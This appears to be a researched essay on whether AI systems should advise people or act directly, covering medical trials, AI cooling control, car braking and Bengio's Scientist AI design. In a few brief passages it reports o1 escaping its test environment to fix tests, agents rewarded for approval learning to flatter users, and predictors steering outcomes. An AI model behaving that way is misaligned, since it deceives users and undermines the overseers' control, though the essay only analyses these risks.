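| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customized GPT | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 with a search tool | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model*, specialized AI | 82.8% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

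(The last row and the 87.5% come from calculations based on the published counts. The trials scored different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

A study with an even newer model found the same order. For a 2026 update of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with access to AI, but worse than the leading models alone. Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

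If those physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 did. So the physicians knew useful things that the model had left out, but they were poor at choosing which of its suggestions to keep.

### What a person can add

All of these trials used prepared cases or images, where someone had already collected the relevant information. Real patients forget symptoms and leave things out. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models that are now outdated, but the review is still a good reason not to assume that a model that outperforms clinicians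 on written cases will do so in a clinic.

The person may also have information that the machine lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. This is a good reason not to follow formulas blindly, but people think they have such information much more often than they actually do, and the hiring managers apparently made this mistake.

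An advantage based on private information can also disappear. The radiologists' advantage came from a clinical history that the AI had not received, and a hospital could give a newer model the same record. It is harder to give a model what a doctor learns by examining a patient, or what a manager learns by knowing a customer for years.

People also seem to have an advantage in rare cases, because a model has had few examples to learn from, but there is little direct evidence. Chanda and colleagues tested models on questions drawn from dermatology case reports published in 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. The best model got 80.5% right with the researchers' search tool. The same model got 93% on the older multiple-choice questions, but some of the difference must come from the format, because the newer questions offered no choices. The researchers also did not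 give the newer questions to doctors, who have seen few rare cases themselves.

People and AI may also work together better when making something than when making a decision. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the combination beat the better of the two working alone by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing or making images, and fell short by 0.27 on decisions. The creation result rested on only 34 comparisons and could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was larger than chance would explain. One plausible reason is that a writer can keep one good paragraph from a draft and throw out the rest, while a doctor choosing between two diagnoses must accept or reject the whole answer.

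A formula can also combine the opinions of people and machines, so that nobody has to decide which advice to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. This is good evidence that human judgment still had value, but it is less encouraging for sellers of advisory tools, because the buyer must pay for a full human opinion on every case and the person no longer has the final say.

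### Dividing the cases

A buyer can instead let the machine decide the cases it handles well and send the others to a person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given the cost of their radiologists' time, the best arrangement sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's estimate. An uncertain estimate is a good reason to refer a case, but showing that estimate to the radiologist made the diagnosis worse.

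In the insurance example, suppose four out of five claims are routine. The agent gets 2% of routine claims and 17% of difficult ones wrong, so its overall error rate is still 5%. The clerk alone gets 5% of routine claims and 10% of difficult ones wrong, which is still 6% overall. If the agent settles the routine claims and passes the difficult ones to the clerk, 3.6% of claims go wrong. The insurer pays $2 for supervision on every claim and $20 for the clerk's time on one claim in five.

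| | An error costs $300 | An error costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settles every claim | $17 | $152 |
| Clerk always uses advice, 5% wrong | $36 | $171 |
| Clerk always uses advice, 3% wrong | $30 | $111 |
| Agent settles routine claims, clerk the rest | $16.80 | $114 |

The split is the cheapest choice when errors cost $300. When they cost $3,000, it costs only slightly more than using a clerk who takes advice unusually well, and it needs only a fifth as much of the clerk's time.

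The arrangement depends on the agent sorting the claims correctly. If the agent is confident but wrong, the clerk never sees the claim, and this can happen when an unusual claim looks routine. The clerk must also be better than the agent at the difficult cases, which may be difficult for people too.

Evidence from medical imaging suggests that software can decide which cases to refer to a person. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a program to choose between an AI's reading and a clinician's. On past British breast screening cases, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The study used recorded decisions, so it did not test how clinicians would behave if they knew they were seeing only the referred cases.

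A system can also mislead people by withholding a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a real problem goes undetected.

Few experiments have directly tested dividing work between people and AI. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three of 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies that did so may have differed in other ways.

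A buyer who tests an advisory tool only by comparing staff with and without it will usually conclude that the tool works, since advice improves most people's decisions. That test can't show whether the staff improve on the tool. The buyer also has to run the machine alone on the same cases and count how many of its right answers the staff overturn and how many of its wrong answers they correct. If the staff alone are more accurate than the machine, advice is likely to be worth paying for. If the machine is more accurate and the staff have no information that it lacks, delegating to it will probably give better results for less money. Dividing the cases between them makes sense when each does better on cases that the buyer can identify beforehand. But the advisory tool is then used only on the difficult cases, and the radiologists did better on uncertain cases without the AI's advice.

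## From recommendations to direct control in industry, farming and transport

In the medical experiments, nobody acted on the AI's answers when it worked alone. Several industries have used the same function for both advice and direct control, often starting with advice to an operator and later moving to closed-loop control, in which the system reads its sensors and changes the settings itself. Because the equipment and the goal stay much the same, these cases show more clearly what people gain by letting the system act.

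### Google's data centers

A data center's computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) remove. Operators control this equipment through setpoints, which are target values for each machine, such as a water temperature. Jim Gao, who led Google's project to improve its cooling, points out in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that even ten machines with ten settings each allow ten billion combinations.

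In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested a system that recommended settings for cooling data centers. They trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how much energy the whole building would use for each unit its computers used. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break operating limits. According to *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), the system cut cooling energy by 40%.

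Operators carried out those recommendations by hand, checking their email about every 15 minutes for the next one, and Gao recalls that they were getting tired of it. Gao and the operators also thought the first recommendations had to be wrong, and tried them only because they were already on site for the test.

Google gave the AI direct control in 2018. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that the idea came from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the AI's advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. This is better evidence of what users want than the hospital studies, because these users had tried good advice before asking to delegate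 the work.

The automatic system repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. It discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects it is unsure about, and picks the ones that should use the least energy.
4. It sends those actions to the data center, where a local control system checks them against its own limits.
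5. The local system carries out the actions that pass.

An operator would have to approve 288 sets of changes a day to keep up with this five-minute cycle. Few of the decisions were urgent, since a person could easily enter a new water temperature within five minutes, but having to do it all day was the problem.

Savings from direct control rose from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months. The higher figure for advice, 40%, is not evidence that advice worked better. It is the reduction in total energy used for cooling during a pilot at a couple of data centers, where project engineers helped carry out the recommendations. The 30% figure came from regular operation at several data centers and measures the reduction in energy per unit of cooling, compared with a historical baseline. Google also gave up some possible savings by keeping the automatic system within narrower limits for safety.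 And if operators had already adopted some practices from the advice, the AI had less left to improve.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticized the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper also cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in another working data center.

### Other buildings and more cautious buyers

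The most careful test of Google's approach took place in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials run with Trane, a maker of building equipment, at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controls, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The cooling systems used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had already tuned the rules for the experiment, so the savings at a typical building might be larger.

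The test shows what AI adds to simple automation. Neither site tried an advice-only version, so it doesn't show what autonomy adds to advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control of industrial cooling. Its first public customer, the drug company Merck, saved 16% in a trial at one cooling plant and had used the system for over two years at a large vaccine factory. The data center company Equinix also uses AI that continuously adjusts temperature and humidity within fixed limits, according to *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026).

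Most data center operators are still unwilling to go this far. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
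| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the tasks listed | 6% | 9% |

In earlier surveys by the same institute, the share of operators who would trust a trained AI with operational decisions at all fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024 (FOSS Force, 2024).

Most operators are reluctant even though they have much more to gain from better cooling than Google does. For every unit of electricity its computers used in 2025, Google used another 0.09 units on cooling and other overhead, while the average in the 2026 survey was 0.52. But outages can be expensive. Among 77 respondents who had recently had a significant outage, 71% put the cost of their worst one at $100,000 or more. These operators are in a similar position to the insurer with expensive errors, except that they are guessing at the agent's error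 rate.

In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) expected operators to favor advisory tools in the short term, even though advice can't save as much energy as automatic control. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Aligned Data Centers is adopting Phaidra's Prism assistant, which looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions but cannot change any settings. The sale shows that a company founded on direct control sees a market for advice, but not that Aligned turned down automation of the same task, since Prism does a different job from Phaidra's cooling controller.

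The industry also has little reliable evidence on AI-controlled cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what an operator's own site would achieve. It describes Google's 2016 result as the best-known benchmark, but that result came from a system that only gave advice.

### Refineries and power stations

Oil refineries and chemical plants faced the same choice decades earlier. Their real-time optimization software uses a model of the plant, sometimes with a million equations, to find the most profitable settings. In the closed-loop version, the software adjusts the model to match current plant data and updates prices and operating limits. It then calculates the best settings and sends them to lower-level controllers, which move the plant toward them minute by minute. In the advisory version, operators receive the settings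 and decide what to do with them.

Umesh Mathur, an engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, says that advisory systems "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". Closed-loop systems, which refineries and petrochemical plants have used for more than 35 years, have paid for themselves in anywhere from under a month to two years. Mathur gives no figures for the advisory systems. Their benefits probably fade because the best settings keep changing as heat exchangers get dirty, catalysts age and prices move, and each change gives the operator more work.

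Advisory software can work well when a plant needs tuning only once. In the 1990s, an American power company tested software that guided operators through adjustments to a coal-fired boiler. *Illinois power's operator advisory system to reduce heat rate and control NOx* reports that emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, fell by more than 20% at full load in less than two weeks. Nobody had tuned the boiler for this before, so there were easy gains, and operators could keep many of them by leaving the new settings alone. Google's operators likewise kept the practices they had learned from the AI's advice.

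Utility boilers need retuning as their load changes. *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers* (1996) describes software that plants could set either to recommend settings to operators or to apply them itself. An early installation in Alabama started with recommendations and then switched to closed-loop control. The developers hoped to cut nitrogen oxides by 10% to 35%, according to *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system*, but that target doesn't distinguish between advisory use and closed-loop control.

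Suncor, a Canadian oil company, is a good counterexample to Mathur's rule, because the effort of following advice matters less when each decision is worth a great deal. Since January 2019 it has used software that recommends settings across an entire oil sands site. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* estimates the benefit at tens of millions of dollars a year. Even a fraction of that would easily pay for operators to read the recommendations and act on them.

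Some advisory systems in this industry are trial versions of automatic ones, so selling the advice may be the first stage in selling automation. *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes controllers that start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the AI's recommendations with their own judgment before handing over control.

Automation also spread first where the job was narrower. When plant-wide optimization was still new, Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining* counted about 5,000 lower-level advanced control systems worldwide, but only about 100 large optimizers in refineries. Cost must explain part of the difference, since the optimizers need detailed models and specialists to maintain them.

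### Tractors that steer and maps that need reading

Tractor drivers try to cover a field in parallel passes without gaps or overlaps. In the 1990s, farmers could buy a satellite-guided light bar, a row of lights that showed the driver which way to steer. Later systems did the steering, while the driver stayed in the cab to watch the equipment and turn the tractor around at the end of each row. In Purdue University's surveys of American farm supply dealers, the share using automatic steering rose from about 5% in 2004 to more than three quarters by 2017, while light bars became less common.

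Farmers also adopted automatic guidance quickly. In *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (2023), Jonathan McFadden and colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that farmers used it on about 5% of the land planted with corn in 2001 and 58% in 2016. They switched mainly to reduce the effort of steering. Following guidance lights for twelve hours was tiring, and small steering mistakes wasted seed and fuel.

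Yield maps have spread more slowly than automatic guidance. A sensor on the harvester records how much grain comes from each part of a field, and software turns the readings into a map. The map might show a poor patch, but the farmer still has to work out whether the cause is drainage, soil or pests, and whether fixing it would pay. Variable-rate equipment can then automatically apply a different amount of seed or fertilizer to each area, but someone has to decide on the amounts first. McFadden and colleagues found that farmers used yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment on only 5% to 25% of the land planted with winter wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice, compared with more than half for automatic guidance.

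The maps don't seem to be less valuable to farmers who use them. In another USDA report, David Schimmelpfennig (2016) estimated that mapping raised the operating profit of corn farms by almost 3%, automatic guidance by 2.5% and variable-rate equipment by 1.1%. But about half of corn and soybean farms had yield sensors, and only a quarter made maps from the data. Many farmers had already paid for the information and left it unused, which points to a lack of time or skill to interpret it. (Farmers who make maps may also be better managers in general, and that would inflate the estimated benefit.)

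Large farms, which can more easily hire someone to interpret the data, use both kinds of technology. According to the USDA, 70% of large crop farms used automatic steering in 2023, and 68% used yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps. So a lack of skill is a reason to buy expertise as well as automation. Steering a straight line is also much easier to automate than working out why a corner of a field grows badly, so comparing automatic steering with yield and soil mapping gives weaker evidence about autonomy than comparing it with the light bar.

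### Telling a train driver when to coast

A train uses less energy if its driver stops accelerating early and lets it roll, but coasting too soon makes it late. Driver advisory systems calculate the best speed from the timetable, the gradients and the train's weight, and show it on a screen in the cab. Railways that use them typically report energy savings of 5% to 15%.

American freight railroads have gone further. Trip Optimizer, which General Electric developed and Wabtec now sells, does a similar calculation and then operates the throttle, much like cruise control in a car. LEADER, a competing system, first prompted the driver and later added automatic control. General Electric put the typical fuel saving from Trip Optimizer at about 10%, which is within the range that other railways report for systems that only advise the driver.

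These figures come mostly from companies that sell or use the systems, and each depends on how well the drivers performed beforehand, so they can't establish that automatic control saves more. The argument for automatic control is that an automatic throttle responds to every recommendation, while even a driver who agrees with them all will follow some late and miss others. A freight locomotive has eight power settings, part of a two-kilometer train can be climbing a hill while the rest is going down, and the driver also has to watch the signals and the track.

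Automatic throttle control doesn't save the driver's wages, because the driver stays in the cab. The mining company Rio Tinto spent about $940 million automating its iron ore railway in Western Australia and began driverless deliveries in 2018. Its trains also no longer had to stop to change crews. The investment made sense on a private railway in a remote area with few crossings and little other traffic, but few railways have those conditions.

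### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

The best measurements of what automatic action adds to advice come from cars. A forward collision warning sounds an alarm when the car approaches another vehicle too quickly. Automatic emergency braking usually gives the same warning, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. Three American studies estimated how much each system reduced crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front.

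| Study | Warning only | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Cicchino, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2017 | 27% | 50% |
| Andrew Leslie and colleagues, General Motors cars, 2019 | 21% | 46% |
| Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, 2022 | 16% | 49% |

Automatic braking prevented roughly two to three times as many of these crashes as a warning did. None of the studies assigned cars to drivers at random, and careful drivers may be more likely to buy safety equipment. But that would affect both columns, and the gap appears even among cars from a single manufacturer.

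The main cause is speed. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 14 meters each second. A driver who takes a second and a half to look up, understand the alarm and press the brake travels 21 meters before the car starts to slow down. A better warning cannot remove all of that delay.

Few drivers turn off collision warnings, as hospital doctors in effect do with alerts they dismiss unread, so switching off explains little of the difference in effectiveness between these warnings and automatic braking. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships, it found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them. Drivers do reject systems that annoy them: only 51% of the cars had lane-keeping systems switched on, which tend to intervene or sound an alarm much more often.

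Sales of automatic braking are weak evidence of what car buyers prefer. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised American regulators to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, so buyers got it whether or not they wanted it. The system also makes mistakes. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened investigations into about 1.7 million Hondas and 416,000 Teslas after hundreds of complaints that the cars had braked for no reason.

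### Limits, feedback and a way back

People accepted automatic control in these cases partly because it could do only a few things. Emergency braking can stop a car but can't choose where it goes. Google's cooling system can adjust pumps and chillers, but only within ranges its operators set. A buyer can therefore roughly estimate the worst such a system could do.

Setting those limits is difficult. The AI that Luo and colleagues tested adjusted only 12 settings, but it had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on predicted sensor readings, such as temperatures. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they struggled to list all the rules in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, so the engineers and managers had to work out together which limits were necessary.

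Quick feedback made it easier to correct such mistakes. The cooling AI received new readings every five minutes, and Luo and colleagues retrained it each day on the results. A farmer can see a crooked row as soon as the tractor makes it. In both cases, success is also simpler to measure than it is for a legal memo or a reply to an angry customer.

All of these systems also let people return to the old method. Google's operators can switch off the AI at any time, and the rule-based controls take over again. In the Trane experiments, the AI returned control to those rules automatically if it found no safe action. A tractor driver can take the wheel. Going back works because the older controls are still in place and, at least in a cooling plant, conditions change slowly enough for those controls to recover from a poor setting.

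Among general-purpose agents, those that write code come closest to meeting these conditions, because their work is easy to test and undo, and a firm can confine them to a copy of the software. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account is much harder to control. Nobody can list everything it must not write to a customer, the customer's reaction may come weeks later, and switching the agent off doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

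Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Even so, if those actions were spread randomly, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a firm could require approval for that work and let the agent do the rest.

A firm can also give a general-purpose agent a narrow job. It might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50, only to the customer's original card, and send every other request to a clerk. Someone has to write and test limits for each job, as the engineers did for the chillers. That effort is worthwhile for a task the agent will repeat thousands of times. For a one-time task, reading and approving the agent's proposal will often be quicker.

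## Whether a system that only advises can be as capable as one that acts

A buyer who wants only advice might still get better advice from an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that can act will also be better at answering questions, because the skills that let a system choose good actions also let it choose what to read, what to calculate and what to learn from. If this is right, sellers of advisory tools will fall behind on quality as well as on cost and speed.

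### Why acting might improve answers

Gwern starts with a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can limit itself to giving answers. It does as well as the tool when actions don't help, and better when they do.

Gwern thinks an agent would usually be better than a system that only advises, because a system learns very little from most data. A system that picks its own data can learn much more from the same effort. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a certain kind of pipe bursts, and knows only that it is within a ten-degree range. Finding it to within a hundredth of a degree takes roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if the engineer starts at the middle of the range and keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the answer.

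Nobody can write good rules for making such choices in every field, so Gwern expects systems to learn to make them by reinforcement learning. The system tries many sequences of choices, and training makes those that led to good results more likely. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and exploring positions that were not in the human games.

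The same skills can help with an ordinary research question. Say an insurer asks an AI whether claims for burst pipes rise in step with the number of freezing nights. From memory, the AI might answer that they probably rise faster, because most pipes survive a light frost. That answer is sensible but gives the insurer no numbers. An AI that can search and run code could find ten years of weather records and claims, write a short program to compare them, and notice that one winter doesn't fit. It could then search for reports about that winter, find that the industry had changed how it counted claims, correct the figures and run the program again. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance, because each depended on the result of the one before.

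### How much searching and reinforcement learning add

In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

| Model | Could browse the web | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1, trained to reason at length | No | 9.9% |
| Deep research, trained to search and reason | Yes | 51.5% |

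Web access alone hardly helped GPT-4o. OpenAI's deep research did far better, largely because the company had used reinforcement learning to train it to search. The comparison somewhat favors deep research, which also used a newer model and had been trained on questions of this kind.

Tools help less when a question depends more on expertise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got 37.5% right unaided and 45.8% when it could search and run code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, got 40.0% unaided and 53.1% with tools. Some of these gains may come from finding the exam's answers online.

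Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that has no tools. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model on problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

It is less clear how much a model learns this way that it didn't already know. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the models solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. The training had mostly made them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. A customer who asks a question once will pay for that reliability, but most of the knowledge seems to have come from learning to predict text.

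### Which actions an adviser needs

These results support Gwern's claim that making choices improves answers. But most of those choices have no effect on anything outside the computer.

| Kind of action | Example | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a computation | Spending longer on the hard part of a question | Computing time |
| Reading | Searching the web or a company database | A wrong answer, or a secret revealed in the search |
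| Changing the world | Sending a payment or running an experiment | Whatever harm the action can do |

Nearly all of Gwern's examples are actions inside a computation, such as concentrating on part of an image or choosing which examples to train on. AlphaGo changed only a simulated board, and deep research only needed to read. A company can therefore sell a system that was trained with reinforcement learning, searches without asking for approval and checks its work with code, and still leave every decision to the customer. Doctors who use OpenEvidence don't want to approve each search of the medical literature, and they keep full control over the patient's treatment when the software searches on its own.

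The boundaries between these kinds of action are imperfect. A system meant only to compute may find a way to do more. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Advice can also change the world when enough people follow it. Gwern points out that drivers who all take the route their phones recommend can make traffic worse.

Someone has to act on the world to find an answer that nobody has recorded. The engineer must freeze some pipes, but the AI can choose each temperature and leave the test to a person. With ten tests that take a day each, waiting for the person adds little delay. Waiting would slow a robot learning to pick things up far more, because it may need many thousands of attempts. Gwern notes that a collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. An AI that only advises is at a disadvantage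 when learning requires many quick trials that developers can't simulate.

A system can be extremely capable without running experiments if good records already exist. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It learned mainly from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

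Gwern's proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, neither of which customers can buy. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The proof does not address whether anyone can trust the answers. An agent that only gives advice has still learned by being rewarded for results, and if it was rewarded for users' approval, it may have learned to flatter them. Yoshua Bengio's objection to agents starts from this problem.

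### Turning an adviser into an agent

A vendor that sells only advice may be unable to stop its customers from automating it. The "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011 now takes a few dozen lines of code:

1. Give the adviser a goal, a list of available actions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask it for the best next action.
3. Carry out that action, for example by running a command or sending an email.
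4. Add the result to the record and return to step 2, until the adviser reports that the job is finished.

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop like this. It attracted enormous interest but often repeated itself or got stuck, because the loop was easy to write but GPT-4 was too unreliable at choosing the next step. Any improvement in an adviser's recommendations also improves the agent that a customer can build from that adviser.

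Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a clever tool would recommend being turned into an agent. Customers can do this without the tool's recommendation, simply to save time. A vendor can forbid automation in its contract, limit the number of questions, or offer the adviser only on a screen and not through an API. These measures also inconvenience customers who don't want to build an agent, and software that can operate a web browser gets around the lack of an API.

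### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that produces theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

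*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that agency depends on a system's available actions, its goals and its intelligence. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the design.

The first step, called contextualization, prepares the data by separating facts from claims. It records a verified measurement as a fact, and most other text as a statement that a particular source made. If the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, the system would learn about the people who write such posts and would treat the shape of the Earth as a separate question.

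The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over several possible explanations.

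Ordinary computer code, called the Scaffold, runs a check called the Guardrail before releasing the Predictor's answer. Suppose someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm is if the user sees that number and if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the Scaffold withholds it.

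The most important rule is that developers must train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happens as a result of its answers. This forbids reinforcement learning based on real-world outcomes. The rule is meant to remove an incentive to cheat, since a forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy can make forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

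Bengio and colleagues use this rule in a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group were dangerous before training, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million.

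Those numbers are illustrative, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. This is plausible, but it needs testing on a trained system. The argument also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not ordinary errors, deliberate misuse or any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

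Someone could easily build such an agent. A company could have a language model write twenty versions of a sales email, ask the Predictor how likely the customer is to buy after reading each one, and automatically send the best. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. Taken literally, this restriction would rule out the question about the customer, who is also an agent, along with a large share of the questions businesses would pay to ask.

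### Could Scientist AI match an agent?

Scientist AI is designed without some of the curiosity that Gwern considers an advantage. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them.

Even if a system only makes predictions, a separate program could use them to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a test has a 90% chance of success if the first is true but a 10% chance if the second is true. A success would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. A test with a 50% chance of success under both theories would leave their probabilities unchanged. The program can rank possible tests by how much they would help distinguish the theories, and a person can run the best one. The 2025 paper likewise argues that probabilistic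 predictions can replace reinforcement-learning agents in designing experiments.

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), inspectable code outside the Predictor would handle searches and tool use. Something would still have to choose what to look up, as Gwern argues, but the Predictor would not make that choice. Such code might search badly. GPT-4o scored only 1.3 points higher on BrowseComp with a browser, which it had not learned to use well.

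But the ban on reinforcement learning may be narrower than it sounds. It covers rewards that depend on an answer's effects, and a reward for solving a fixed mathematics problem doesn't depend on what anyone does with the solution. Fornasiere and colleagues also require neutrality only from the part of the system that estimates probabilities. The part that generates ideas can be less trustworthy, because the estimator checks its work. LawZero might therefore keep much of the benefit that DeepSeek found, though it would have to show that the estimator can catch a persuasive but wrong argument.

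LawZero has no working product to compare with an agent yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. LawZero's *Research* page includes the design papers and a study of whether small open models can detect changes to their internal activity. That study is useful safety research, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI can answer questions well.

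### Many services or one controllable tool

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether highly capable AI had to be a single general agent. Drexler described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and a third estimate the cost, while engineers choose among the designs. The collection becomes more general as AI makes it faster to develop new services.

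Drexler's model allows services to act, and to learn by reinforcement, as long as each has a bounded job. Google's cooling controller is a good example. The general-purpose models that now write code, draft letters and analyze data fit the description badly, because one model does work that Drexler expected to be divided among specialized services. Firms can still use such a model as though it were several services by giving each copy a narrow task and few permissions. They will do so if that costs less than supervising one copy with access to everything.

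In the 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI tools people can control will provide almost everything they want from the technology, including new medicines and safer roads. He says governments should set safety standards that companies must meet before selling more powerful systems.

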